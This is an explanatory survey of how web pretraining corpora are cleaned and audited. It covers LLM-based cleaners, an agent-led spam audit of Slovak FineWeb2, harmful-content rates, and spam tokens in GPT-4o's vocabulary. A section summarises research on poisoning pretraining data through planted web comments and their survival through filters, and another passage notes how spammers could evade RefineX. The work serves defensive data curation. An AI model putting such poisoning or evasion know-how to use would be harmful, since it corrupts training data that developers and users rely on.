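In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a single 0.6-billion-parameter model that takes all the visible text on a page, before any extractor has run, and removes the boilerplate. The model then keeps, edits, deletes or rewrites the page.

The researchers used several methods to clean the same 18 million Common Crawl pages and trained models on the results. The table gives average scores for 1.4-billion-parameter models on DCLM's 22 tasks. In DataOrchestra, another 2026 system, one model sends parts of each page to other models, which remove lines or rewrite the text.

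| Method | GPU hours for 18 million pages | GPU seconds per page | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | none | none | 22.5 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | not reported | not reported | 25.3 |
| ProX, edits only | 147 | 0.03 | 23.4 |
| UltraX | 180 | 0.04 | 26.2 |
| DataOrchestra | 1,652 | 0.33 | 25.6 |
| ReScraper | 494 | 0.10 | 27.3 |

ReScraper needed twice as many GPU hours as training the 1.4-billion-parameter model (240), although a developer can reuse a cleaned corpus for many models. Rewriting every page with a large model would take far more GPU time. Bi and colleagues used 12,480 GPU hours to clean nearly 5 million pages with their 72-billion-parameter model, or about nine seconds of GPU time per page.

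Yu and colleagues also switched off ReScraper's operations one at a time. The score fell to 26.7 without edits, 25.2 without rewriting and 25.0 without deleting whole pages. Repeated runs of a smaller model had a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the 0.6-point drop without edits is weak evidence that they help. A typical deletion within a page covered only about six words, so the experiment hardly tests pages like the example page, where almost a third of the words should be deleted.

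### The example page after cleaning

A perfect line cleaner would leave only the ten medical paragraphs, as C4's punctuation rule does. A classifier trained on the wording of lines should be harder to fool than that rule, because adding full stops to the spam phrases wouldn't be enough to get them past it.

In testing, however, the FinerWeb classifier wrongly rejected 9% of clean lines. At that rate it would delete about one of the ten paragraphs and leave roughly 630 words of medicine. Some of the adult phrases might also survive, because the classifier was worst at separating offensive content from the other categories.

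If the phrases come last, an editing model could remove them with one command that deletes lines 11 to 40. But ProX might drop the whole page before editing it, because Zhou and colleagues trained its page stage partly on scores from a prompt like FineWeb-Edu's, which would probably rate this page low.

If spam is mixed into the paragraphs, a line classifier can't separate it from the prose, but an editing model can cut a phrase out of a sentence. RefineX skips the deletion if the phrase appears more than once on the same line, because it might remove the wrong copy. A spammer could exploit that by repeating each phrase within a paragraph. Zhao and colleagues trained UltraX to include enough surrounding words to identify a single copy.

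Even perfect cleaning may add little to the corpus. The 700 words come from a published paper, so if the corpus already contains the paper, dropping the whole page loses nothing. Cleaning also doesn't help MinHash detect the duplication, because the cleaned page is still much shorter than the paper. Cleaning part of a page is more valuable when an intruder has added spam to a page whose text exists nowhere else.

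### Lost references, formulas and tables

A cleaner trained on ordinary web pages may treat parts of a scholarly paper as junk. FinerWeb-10BT labels references and programming code as low-quality text. References made up 19% of the low-quality lines, more than promotion and spam at 16%, and the classifier recognised them better than any other category. It would probably delete a paper's reference list more reliably than the adult phrases beside it. A developer could use the separate categories to keep references and code, but Henriksson and colleagues deleted lines using only the probability that a line was clean.

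The instructions behind ReScraper are more protective of scholarly text. Yu and colleagues told the model that labelled its training pages to keep abstracts, bibliographies and technical terms, and to delete pages that contained only keyword stuffing. In one of their examples, ReScraper kept each row of a table readable, while the extractor resiliparse ran the cells together.

Several teams have measured damage to web pages in general:

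- Zhao and colleagues found that ProX's edits left nothing of 5.33 million pages in one corpus, a quarter of the total. UltraX emptied about 13%. Some of these pages were no doubt worthless.
- Bi and colleagues scored pages before and after cleaning with an automatic quality rater. Among pages that started with 4 out of 5, ProX's edits lowered the score of 5.6% and raised that of 8.3%. RefineX lowered 4.9% and raised 12.7%.

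The closest evidence on technical text comes from OpenWebMath, a corpus of mathematical web pages. Zhou and colleagues continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on it and tested the model on nine sets of mathematical problems. The average score was 21.5 with the original corpus, 18.4 after rule-based filtering and 25.7 after ProX, so ProX seems to have kept most of what these tests require. But ProX made most of its cuts by dropping whole pages, which reduced the corpus from 15 billion tokens to 5.5 billion. Its edits to the remaining pages removed only another 0.8 billion, so the scores don't show how many formulas those edits deleted. None of the papers on these systems counts the references, formulas or table rows lost from scholarly pages.

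### Spam and false claims in fluent prose

Rewriting can hide where a text came from, because a good paraphrase removes the clumsy grammar, repeated phrases and keyword lists that help a filter recognise spam. If the page contains a false claim, a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim and improves the English.

The Wikipedia prompt used for Nemotron-CC is risky because it calls for a paraphrase in high-quality English without giving the model the option of leaving out spam or rejecting the text. Each segment can hold up to 512 tokens, including the prompt, so all 300 words of the example page's spam could fit in one segment if they came first and the page fell into the lowest quality level. The model would then have to turn a block of adult search terms into encyclopaedic prose. The developers discard results shorter than 50 tokens, which would remove a brief refusal but not a fluent paragraph.

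ReScraper's rewriting model was instructed to delete irrelevant material. But Yu and colleagues chose the pages for rewriting from those that another model had judged worthless, as long as they got at least one point from FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Even a page full of adverts can get one point. One of their examples describes website design as covering "various aptitudes and controls", which reads like "skills and disciplines" after a spammer's program has replaced the words with synonyms. The instructions for ReScraper itself include the warning that "a missed rescue loses one page, a bad paraphrase pollutes the corpus", but the researchers also trained it to rewrite borderline pages more often instead of deleting them.

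There is some evidence that rewritten text passes later checks more easily. In Yu and colleagues' tests, rewriting raised pages' scores from both FineWeb-Edu's classifier and a separate quality rater. When a large language model judged the text that each method kept from the poorest pages, it rated 51% of ReScraper's texts as worth keeping, against at most 32% for the other methods. These gains may reflect real improvements, but the judge read only the cleaned text, so it couldn't distinguish a recovered article from well-disguised spam.

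Yu and colleagues checked their rewrites by measuring how similar in meaning each was to its source, and the average similarity was 0.89 out of 1. This check can catch a paraphrase that changes the subject, but not a false claim that was already in the source, and it may miss a single changed number.

Bi and colleagues told their large model only to delete text, but its cleaned pages still contained between 5.5 and 19.3 new words per 1,000 tokens, depending on the quality of the original. ProX's edits added at most 0.32, and RefineX's added none because it can only delete. Many of the new words may be harmless spelling corrections, so these figures aren't a rate of factual errors. None of the three groups (Su and colleagues, Bi and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues) counted how many false statements rewriting introduced or how much spam it made acceptable to later filters.

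Developers can reduce the risk by keeping records. Yu and colleagues tag each text with the operation that produced it, and Su and colleagues published their rewritten text separately from the original pages. Developers can't tell from a tag alone whether the source was spam, so they also need to keep the original text and its address and run the spam checks on those.

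## Auditing a filtered corpus for what got through

Filters always miss some spam, and their scores can't show how much, because the remaining spam scored well. To estimate the amount, a developer has to audit the finished corpus by having people read samples and then counting how many similar pages it contains. Published audits have found a lot of spam in filtered corpora, but they usually label a whole page or a single line as good or bad, so they show little about how many pages mix spam with scholarly text.

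### How an audit works

An audit has four main steps:

1. Draw samples to read. A random sample represents the whole corpus but contains few examples of anything rare, so auditors often add pages that look suspicious, such as those with many words from an adult word list.
2. Write a test for each defect. A test is a rule that a computer can run on every page, such as "contains at least three listed adult words". Tests take the least computation if they use information already stored with each page, like its address or word count.
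3. Have a speaker of the language label some of the pages that each test selects, mixed with random control pages. The labelling should be blinded, so that the annotator doesn't know why a page is in the sample.
4. Measure prevalence, which is the share of the corpus that the test selects. Multiplying it by the test's precision (the share of selected pages that are truly defective) gives an estimate of how much of the corpus has the defect.

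These steps don't measure recall, the share of all defective pages that the test selects. To measure it, the auditor would have to find the defective pages that the test missed, which takes a very large random sample if they are rare.

Rare defects are also easy to miss in the first step. If a kind of page has prevalence p, a random sample of n pages contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A sample of 300 pages is practically certain to include a kind with 5% prevalence, but has only a 45% chance of including one with 0.2% prevalence.

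### The Slovak part of FineWeb2

FineWeb2 covers more than a thousand languages with a single pipeline, so its developers couldn't check each one. *FineWeb2* credits nine people with inspecting the data in their native languages. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan audited the Slovak part, 26.5 million documents from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 with read-only tools for querying the corpus, carried out the first two steps. It could count documents without limit but read at most 300 per run, and its instructions didn't name any kind of defect. Over three runs it wrote seven different tests. A native Slovak speaker then labelled 12 to 21 documents for each test, along with 25 random controls, without seeing their web addresses. A document counted as defective if it wasn't mostly in Slovak or the annotator called it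 junk.

| What the test selects | Share of documents | Defects found | 95% interval for defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages on two free-hosting domains | 5.32% | 14 of 19 | 0.51–0.88 |
| Pages with 3 or more listed adult words | 0.39% | 16 of 19 | 0.62–0.94 |
| The same, outside Slovak and Czech domains | 0.36% | 10 of 12 | 0.55–0.95 |
| Pages with more than 5 listed adult words | 0.20% | 20 of 20 | 0.84–1.00 |
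| Pages whose address starts with "slo." | 0.28% | 1 of 14 | 0.01–0.31 |
| Pages that three language identifiers call Czech | 0.17% | 17 of 21 | 0.60–0.92 |
| The same, outside the free-hosting domains | 0.12% | 9 of 17 | 0.31–0.74 |

Two of the 25 control documents were defective, a rate of 0.08. The labels therefore support six of the seven tests.

#### The content farm

The largest finding is a content farm of 1,408,437 mass-produced pages on 2,851 hosts, all on two domains of Google's free Firebase hosting service. The agent described the pages as incoherent text stitched together from scraped fragments, including finance glossaries, news and unrelated questions and answers. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina described this technique, phrase stitching, in 2005.

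The two domains account for 5.32% of the documents in the corpus, but some of those documents are legitimate. At a defect rate of 0.74, defective pages from these domains make up about 3.9% of the corpus, with a range of 2.7% to 4.7% based on the interval in the table. Dropping both domains would also remove some good pages.

The farm's share of the training text is larger than its share of the documents because its pages are long. They average 1,011 words, against 438 for the whole corpus, so

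word share = document share × (words per farm page / words per page overall) = 5.32% × 1,011 / 438 = 12.3%.

A model trains on tokens, so a group of pages' share of words is closer to what the model would learn from than its share of documents. For example, pages whose address starts with "slo." are 0.28% of documents but 3.22% of words.

The farm's pages got through because they looked good on every signal the pipeline recorded. Their average language score was 0.98, and the pipeline required only 0.667. MinHash found no near-duplicates. Šuppa and colleagues then tried stricter thresholds: a language score of at least 0.9, at most two near-duplicates in a group, and agreement among three other language identifiers. These thresholds kept 86.6% of the farm's pages but 52.0% of all other documents, so applying them would have raised the farm's share of the corpus from 5.3% to about 8.6%.

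The results of auditing a single crawl would have depended heavily on which crawl was chosen. The farm appears in only 23 of the 96 snapshots, and it makes up 38.7% of one from 2023 but only 0.39% of the last one.

#### The adult keyword networks

Three of the tests select adult spam, and each selects 0.20 to 0.39% of documents. These shares can't be added, because the broadest test includes every document that the other two select. The pages contain lists of pornographic search phrases, many machine-translated into Slovak, and the agent reported scraped fragments of Slovak sentences among the phrases. They are mixed pages only in a loose sense, because the copied prose is broken up, while on the example page it is intact.

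All 20 labelled pages from the strictest test were defective, but this doesn't prove that every page it selects is. If the true rate were 0.90, a sample of 20 would still contain 20 defects about 12% of the time. The usual formula for a margin of error fails here because it gives an interval from 1 to 1. The researchers used the Wilson interval instead. For a measured rate p in n labels, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

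( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n).

When p = 1, the term under the root reduces to z²/4n², so the part after the ± sign is z²/2n. The upper end is then exactly 1, and the lower end is

1 / (1 + z²/n) = n / (n + z²) = 20 / (20 + 3.84) = 0.84.

If an auditor finds no mixed pages in a random sample of 300 documents, the same formula gives an interval of 0 to 1.3% for their prevalence. A corpus the size of Slovak FineWeb2 could therefore still contain as many as 335,000 of them.

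#### The finding that the labels didn't support

The agent also reported a network of machine-translated health articles on domains that looked hijacked or repurposed, including one named after a medical college. The annotator found only one defect in 14 of these documents, a rate no worse than that of the random controls.

This result may reflect the labeling more than the pages themselves. The instructions allowed decent translations to count as good text, and the annotator saw neither the pages' addresses nor the other copies of the articles. The annotator also labeled 12 of the 14 documents before the researchers clarified that fluent text is still junk if a page exists only to place links or keywords. Nobody checked whether the medical claims were true. The network might therefore be a real problem that an annotator can't detect by reading one page at a time, but the audit provides no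 evidence that it is.

The labels would probably also miss the example page. The annotator could call a document good, noisy or junk, and noisy meant real content with debris around it. The example page fits that description fairly well, but noisy documents didn't count as defects. An audit meant to find mixed pages would need a separate label for them.

#### Did the agent help?

Šuppa and colleagues compared the agent with a simpler method. They drew 300 documents in one of four ways, showed the same model the metadata and first 400 characters of each, and asked it to propose tests. They counted a test as confirmed if it had at least five labelled documents and at least half of them were defective.

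| Method | Documents read | Confirmed tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 300 | 2 | $1.22 |
| Lowest language scores | 300 | 4 | $1.03 |
| Disagreement between language identifiers | 300 | 2 | $1.16 |
| Largest groups of near-duplicates | 300 | 2 | $1.06 |
| Agent, first run | 197 | 2 | $2.21 |
| Agent, second run | 180 | 3 | $2.84 |
| Agent, third run | 173 | 3 | $2.45 |

The sample of documents with the lowest language scores led to more confirmed tests than any agent run, at less than half the cost. Even the random sample was enough to find the content farm, since 300 documents should include about 16 of its pages. For the adult keyword networks, only the agent's tests had labels to confirm them, but ranking documents by how many listed adult words they contained would have led to the same pages. The low-score sample also led to a confirmed test for a separate, much smaller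 adult spam farm of 1,717 pages.

The agent provided more information with each of its tests, including the exact prevalence and an explanation of why the filters had missed the pages. For the other tests, the researchers had to measure prevalence themselves. That takes only a simple count, so a developer on a small budget could reasonably start with the samples.

Two minor findings come closest to mixed pages. The first, found in one of the samples, was an advertising widget inserted into pages on unrelated sites. The second came from a separate run with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which flagged 18,887 documents (0.07% of the corpus) in which advertising text interrupted an article. That run cost $8.17, and no one labelled its new findings.

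The seven finished tests cost almost nothing to run, since together they scan the 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds without a GPU. Having the model classify every document would cost about $90,000, or $12,000 counting only the price of the tokens. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison understates the cost of the tests, because earlier processing had already computed the language scores and word counts that the tests use.

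The audit covers one language, and a single annotator provided all 255 labels. It doesn't measure recall, so the corpus may contain spam that none of the tests select. It also doesn't compare models trained with and without the selected pages, so it isn't known how much removing them would help.

### How much results vary by annotator and language

A Wilson interval accounts for sampling error but not for the annotator's judgement, which can matter more. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) reports a manual check of a multilingual web corpus in 23 languages, averaging 348 documents per language. Annotators marked text as unnatural if, for example, it was a list of search keywords or an obvious machine translation. One Czech annotator marked 34% of documents as unnatural, and another marked 1%. An audit with a single annotator can't show whether that person is unusually strict.

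Pornography was easier to recognise and made up less than 2% of documents in most of the languages. For an earlier release of the same corpus, *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) gives pornography rates of around 0 to 3%. About 10% of documents were unnatural on average, and up to 30% in some languages.

Results from one language may not apply to another, even with the same pipeline. *propella-1* (2026) compares six languages in FineWeb2 and finds that they differ considerably in quality, commercial bias and educational value. Finding that 5.32% of one language's part comes from a single content farm therefore doesn't justify assuming the same share for Finnish or French.

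Auditing by website is quicker than auditing by page. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, inspected the 250 sites that contributed the most texts to their corpora of western South Slavic languages. Bad sites among these 250 held 15% of all texts in the 2024 crawl, up from 1% in the 2021–2022 crawl. Most of the problems were machine-generated or machine-translated text, and the researchers suspect that new text generators caused the increase.

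This method catches large spam sites and takes little time, but it misses spam spread across thousands of small ones. It would also miss a few mixed pages on a university's website, because almost everything else on the site is fine.

### Harmful content in Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb

Early audits counted words or labelled individual lines. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) searched 5.8 million pages from a 2020 crawl for sexual terms and found at least one in 2.36% of pages and ten or more in 0.73%. Among the third of pages that a language model rated most similar to good text, only 0.08% had ten or more.

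Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, had volunteers label samples of up to 100 lines from 205 corpora in many languages. Fifteen of the samples contained no correct sentences. Averages across languages depended heavily on the weighting. In the OSCAR corpus, 0.48% of lines were pornographic when every language counted equally, but 1.63% when languages were weighted by size. Labelling by line doesn't reveal mixed pages, because a line sampled from the example page would be either clean medical text or plain spam.

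Language models have since made it possible to label far more pages. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They distinguished toxic pages, which promote something harmful or are explicitly sexual, from topical ones, which discuss such subjects neutrally, as a guide to sexual health would.

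| Corpus | Toxic, all kinds | Toxic, sexual | Topical, all kinds | Topical, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 1.4% |

Each figure is a share of the pages in that corpus. Both filtered corpora have much less toxic sexual content than Common Crawl, but FineWeb has nearly as much toxic content overall as Common Crawl, partly because pages that encourage self-harm or extreme dieting make up 1.6% of FineWeb and 0.9% of Common Crawl. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower toxicity in both filtered corpora to keyword filters. That explanation fits C4, but FineWeb's developers don't describe using a word list, so other filters probably account for some of the difference.

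The study covers only English and doesn't measure spam. Many of the sexual pages may be ordinary pornography sites with no keyword stuffing. If the example page had been in the sample, the study would have counted it under one or more kinds of harm without recording that most of its text was a medical paper.

#### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

The researchers tested their GPT-4o prompt on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. For toxic content, its precision was 0.87 and its recall 0.79. These figures don't apply directly to the table, because precision depends on how common toxic pages are, and they were much more common in the test set than on the web.

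Suppose a classifier flags 80% of bad pages and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If a third of the pages are bad, 98% of the flagged pages really are bad. If only 2% of the pages are bad, the figure drops to 62%, although the classifier hasn't changed. In general, if r is the recall, f is the share of good pages wrongly flagged and p is the true share of bad pages, the share that the classifier flags is

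q = r·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (r − f).

In the second case the classifier flags 2.58% of pages, and the formula recovers the true 2%. But f is hard to measure accurately enough, because when bad pages are rare, a small error in f causes a large error in the result.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages in Common Crawl contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The detector's false positives were unusually easy to measure. Hardly any such text existed before 2022, so nearly everything the detector flags in older crawls is a mistake. The estimate corrects for these errors and for missed pages. Much of the AI text isn't spam. An auditor looking for keyword stuffing can't copy the method exactly, because spam was already common before Common Crawl existed.

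The auditor can draw a sample the way Visokay and colleagues did. They divided websites into six groups by how well other sites link to them, sampled extra pages from the small groups, and weighted the results by each group's true size. The estimated share of AI text ranged from 11.6% in the best-connected group to 27.5% in the least connected.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1% of the pages in a corpus contain words from a list of adult terms. The auditor reads 500 pages from this group and 500 from the rest, and finds 50 mixed pages in the first group and none in the second. The estimate is 1% × 0.10 + 99% × 0 = 0.1% of the corpus. At that rate, a simple random sample of 1,000 pages would contain only one mixed page on average. But the rate in the second group could still be as high as 0.8%, so most of the uncertainty comes from pages without adult words, which could easily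 include gambling spam.

### Tracing known text through the filters

Audits look at what remains in a corpus, so they can't show what share of the original spam the filters removed. Two studies from 2026 instead started with text of known origin and measured how much of it survived filtering.

#### Comments on ordinary pages

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies comments that outsiders leave on web pages. A page with an unwanted comment resembles a mixed page because most of its text is legitimate. The researchers substituted test text for existing comments in stored copies of pages and posted nothing on live sites. They ran the altered copies through an extractor and the filters used for Olmo 3.

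| Stage | Survivors, as a share of what reached the stage | Survivors, as a share of all test comments |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Address lists and counting rules | 28.8% | 20.7% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 8.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 3.9% |

Together, the three filters kept 5.5% of the extractor's output (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471). With the original comments in place, they kept 7.2%, and the researchers report no significant difference. This is about what one would expect from filters that judge whole pages. Many of the pages the language filter removed were presumably not in English.

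The researchers detected comments on only 3.4% of the crawled pages. Multiplying this by the survival rates gives their estimate that 0.13% of all crawled pages pass through the whole pipeline with surviving comments. They compare this with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in *Olmo 3*'s corpus, but that is a share of a finished corpus. Pages with surviving comments would make up more than 0.13% of a finished corpus, because the filters remove most other crawled pages too.

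The researchers also tested rewriting by a language model, and about two thirds of the test claims meant to sway a reader's opinion kept their meaning.

#### Machine-generated mazes and defective code

Some website owners use tools against AI crawlers. One kind produces an endless maze of machine-generated pages to waste a crawler's time, and another produces technical text and code with deliberate mistakes. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran samples of these tools' output through their own reproductions of several public pipelines, along with ordinary text for comparison.

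| Text | Kept by FineWeb's pipeline | Kept by C4's | Kept by DCLM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze pages archived by Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Technical text with deliberate mistakes | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English, which lowers all the figures in the last row. The second and third rows are more informative, and none of the three pipelines seems to select for correctness there. C4's keeps about half of both the faulty text and the genuine documentation, DCLM's keeps almost none of either, and FineWeb's keeps more of the faulty text than of the documentation.

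The result for code is even clearer. The filters for StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of the code meant to contain mistakes and 95.0% of ordinary source code from GitHub. Three annotators had checked a sample of 164 documents from the first group and found real defects in 66.5%. The share was 65.2% among the checked documents that the filters kept, so filtering barely changed it.

The 3.0% and the 93.6% aren't comparable, because they come from different pipelines. The first is a share of the archived pages from one maze, and the second is a share of code documents collected directly from one service. Neither measures how common such material is on the web or in any corpus.

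Language models wouldn't have replaced the human annotators well here. The three people agreed almost perfectly on which documents were defective, with a kappa of 0.92. Six language models given the same instructions agreed with them much less, with kappas of 0.16 to 0.57. Models may do better at finding mixed pages, because keyword spam is much easier to recognise than a subtle error in a program, but a developer should check this against human labels first.

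Zhang and colleagues also looked for the maze in the published version of FineWeb, using data from two crawls that had captured 36 of the maze's pages. At a survival rate of 3.0%, about one page should have got through, and they found one. This suggests that their copy of the pipeline behaves much like the original, though one page is very little evidence.

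## What a model's vocabulary reveals about spam in its training data

Outsiders can't audit a corpus that its developer keeps secret, but they can often read the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that make up its input and output. The list for OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 200,000 entries. A program chooses the entries by how often they appear in a sample of text, so if the sample contains enough spam, spam phrases end up on the list.

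### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary in four steps:

1. Cut the sample into chunks, usually at spaces, and cut each chunk into its smallest units.
2. Count every pair of neighbouring units inside the chunks.
3. Merge the most common pair into a new token and add it to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary is full.

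Suppose each letter stands for one Chinese character. A tiny sample contains the gambling phrase ABCD 50 times, and the ordinary words AB 30 times, CD 10 times and CE 40 times.

| Merge | Pair counts | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+B 80, C+D 60, B+C 50, C+E 40 | AB |
| 2 | C+D 60, AB+C 50, C+E 40 | CD |
| 3 | AB+CD 50, C+E 40 | ABCD |
| 4 | C+E 40 | CE |

After three merges the whole gambling phrase is a single token. If the vocabulary had room for only three new tokens, the phrase would get in and the ordinary word CE would not. (Real BPE starts from bytes, three to a Chinese character, so its first merges only rebuild the characters.)

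BPE counts every occurrence of a phrase, so a page that repeats one 67 times adds 67 to the count. BPE also normally processes each space-separated chunk individually, as *Train It and Forget It* (2025) explains. Chinese has no spaces between words, so an entire search phrase can become one token, while a three-word English phrase can't. The lack of English spam phrases in a vocabulary therefore isn't evidence that the English text was clean.

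BPE numbers tokens roughly in the order it creates them, so common tokens get low numbers. Each merge joins the most common pair at that step, so *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses the order of merges to estimate the mix of text a vocabulary was built from.

### The polluted tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, Tianle Cai posted a list of its longest Chinese tokens. The longest means "free Japanese porn video to watch", according to an MIT Technology Review article in the AI Incident Database. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes the magazine's report that more than 90 of the 100 longest came from spam websites.

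Some of this spam appears on reputable sites. Fanatical Futurist (2024) describes a search-results page on a US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese porn site. The porn site's name also appears in at least five GPT-4o tokens, though this doesn't show that OpenAI used that page.

In August 2025 Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a team mostly from Tsinghua University, published a much fuller count in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. They define a polluted token as one whose content is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese. Twelve native speakers labelled GPT-4o's Chinese tokens. Many look innocent, so the labellers searched Google for the doubtful ones and checked whether at least three of the first five results were adult or gambling sites. For example, one token that means "green grass" is also the name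 of a pornographic app.

The researchers trained a language model to label other models' vocabularies, with Google results as context. The table covers tokens of more than two Chinese characters. "Other" includes unofficial game servers, video sites and meaningless fragments.

| Vocabulary | Gambling | Adult | Other | Total | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 459 | 219 | 95 | 773 | 46.6% |
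| BLOOM | 0 | 8 | 110 | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 13 | 1 | 34 | 48 | 1.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 6 | 11 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5.77% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The count of 773 is more reliable than the percentage. A share of 46.6% implies about 1,660 long tokens, but a screenshot of the labelling tool shows only 923, which would make the share 84%. The share that is pornography or gambling is "more than 23%" in the paper's abstract, but the two categories add up to 41% in the table. By any of these figures, GPT-4o's vocabulary is far more polluted than the others.

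OpenAI's corpus was not necessarily dirtier by the same factor. GPT-4's vocabulary has fewer than 900 Chinese, Japanese and Korean tokens in total, and many of the longer ones are programming terms, so its score of zero is weak evidence of a clean corpus. Alibaba's Qwen team started from GPT-4's vocabulary and added common Chinese characters and words, which could have kept spam out of the vocabulary whatever the corpus contained.

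Like word lists, the automatic labeller also flagged some ordinary terms as polluted. The tokens it labelled "adult" in DeepSeek's vocabulary include the Chinese for "sexual disease", and the only polluted token it found in Google's Gemma vocabulary means "of game". The real numbers of polluted tokens in these vocabularies are probably even lower.

The problem extends beyond Chinese. *KORMo* (2025), which describes an open Korean model, reports harmful or sensitive tokens in the vocabularies of several Korean-specialised models.

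### Estimating how much spam there was

Zhang and colleagues then tried to estimate how often each polluted phrase occurred in the text used to build the vocabulary. They started from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the 1,000th most common word should occur about ten times as often as the 10,000th.

They built BPE vocabularies from four open corpora, counted how often each token occurred, and fitted the curve

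F(i) = e^a · i^b,

where i is the token's number in the vocabulary and F its estimated frequency. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, with a slope b of −1 if Zipf's law holds exactly. The real points form a broad band, so the researchers fitted one line through the middle and two more near the edges. The polluted share of the Chinese text is then

R = Σ F(i)·S(i) over polluted tokens / Σ F(i)·S(i) over all Chinese tokens,

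where S(i) is the token's length in bytes.

In one of two checks on the method, they mixed known Chinese pages into each open corpus and tested whether the true frequencies in one corpus fell between the edge lines from another. For three of the corpora, at least 96% did. For Dolma, only 60 to 69% fell between the lines from the other corpora. Even the high figures don't show that the method is precise, because the edge lines are far apart by design.

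The other check used mC4, the multilingual version of C4. The method estimated that 3.13% of the dataset's Chinese text was polluted, while the true figure was 2.14%. The estimate is close enough to show the scale of the problem, but it is too high by almost half. The breakdown into gambling, adult and other spam was less accurate.

#### The 0.5% estimate for GPT-4o

Nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-4o's corpus in the same way. Zhang and colleagues picked one token, the Chinese name of a Japanese adult performer, because three fragments of the name are also tokens and occur only as parts of it. The name is token number 185,946, which by their formula corresponds to about 0.000085% of the Chinese text.

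They then found pages in Common Crawl that contain the name and measured what share of the text on those pages it takes up. Their published figures imply a share of about 0.017%, so pages tied to the performer would make up

0.000085% / 0.017% = 0.5%

of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. As a test, they mixed such pages into the Pile, another open corpus, at a rate of 0.5% and built a new vocabulary. The name came out as token 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and so did the three fragments. Other rates gave clearly different positions.

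This evidence is still very indirect. The calculation divides one tiny estimate by another, so if the pages in OpenAI's sample repeated the name twice as often as those in Common Crawl, the result would be 0.25%. The Pile is mostly English, so the test with planted pages concerns a share of all text, not of Chinese text. Most importantly, a vocabulary reflects only the text used to build it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) notes that developers typically build the vocabulary separately, from a smaller dataset, and they may filter that dataset differently from the training corpus.

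The researchers also say that the performer's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello". Most of that difference seems to come from the formula, which weights tokens by length. The name has five characters and the greeting two, a ratio of 2.5. The two tokens' positions in the vocabulary (185,946 and 188,633) are so close that their estimated counts are nearly the same.

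### A mixed page in mC4

A vocabulary can't show whether a phrase came from pure spam pages or mixed ones, because BPE adds up the counts from both. For direct evidence, Zhang and colleagues looked in mC4 and found a Chinese news page from October 2019. Most of the text is ordinary news, but gambling phrases fill the beginning and end. One of these phrases, a lottery game's name that is also a GPT-4o token, appears 67 times.

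The page proves that at least one mixed page got into a well-known filtered corpus. But it contains news rather than scholarly text, and because the researchers picked it as an illustration, it can't show how common such pages are.

The mix of spam also varies between corpora and over time. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) finds many lottery phrases in mC4 but mostly video and adult templates in OSCAR, and the most frequent spam phrases in Common Crawl change from year to year. A vocabulary therefore contains spam phrases that were common when its developer built it.

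### Why GPT-4o fails on its own tokens

Models handle polluted tokens especially poorly, even though each of these phrases has a token of its own. Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to explain each Chinese token and to repeat it. DeepSeek-V3 graded the explanations, and a repetition counted as correct only if it matched exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Explained, normal | Explained, polluted | Repeated, normal | Repeated, polluted |
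|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

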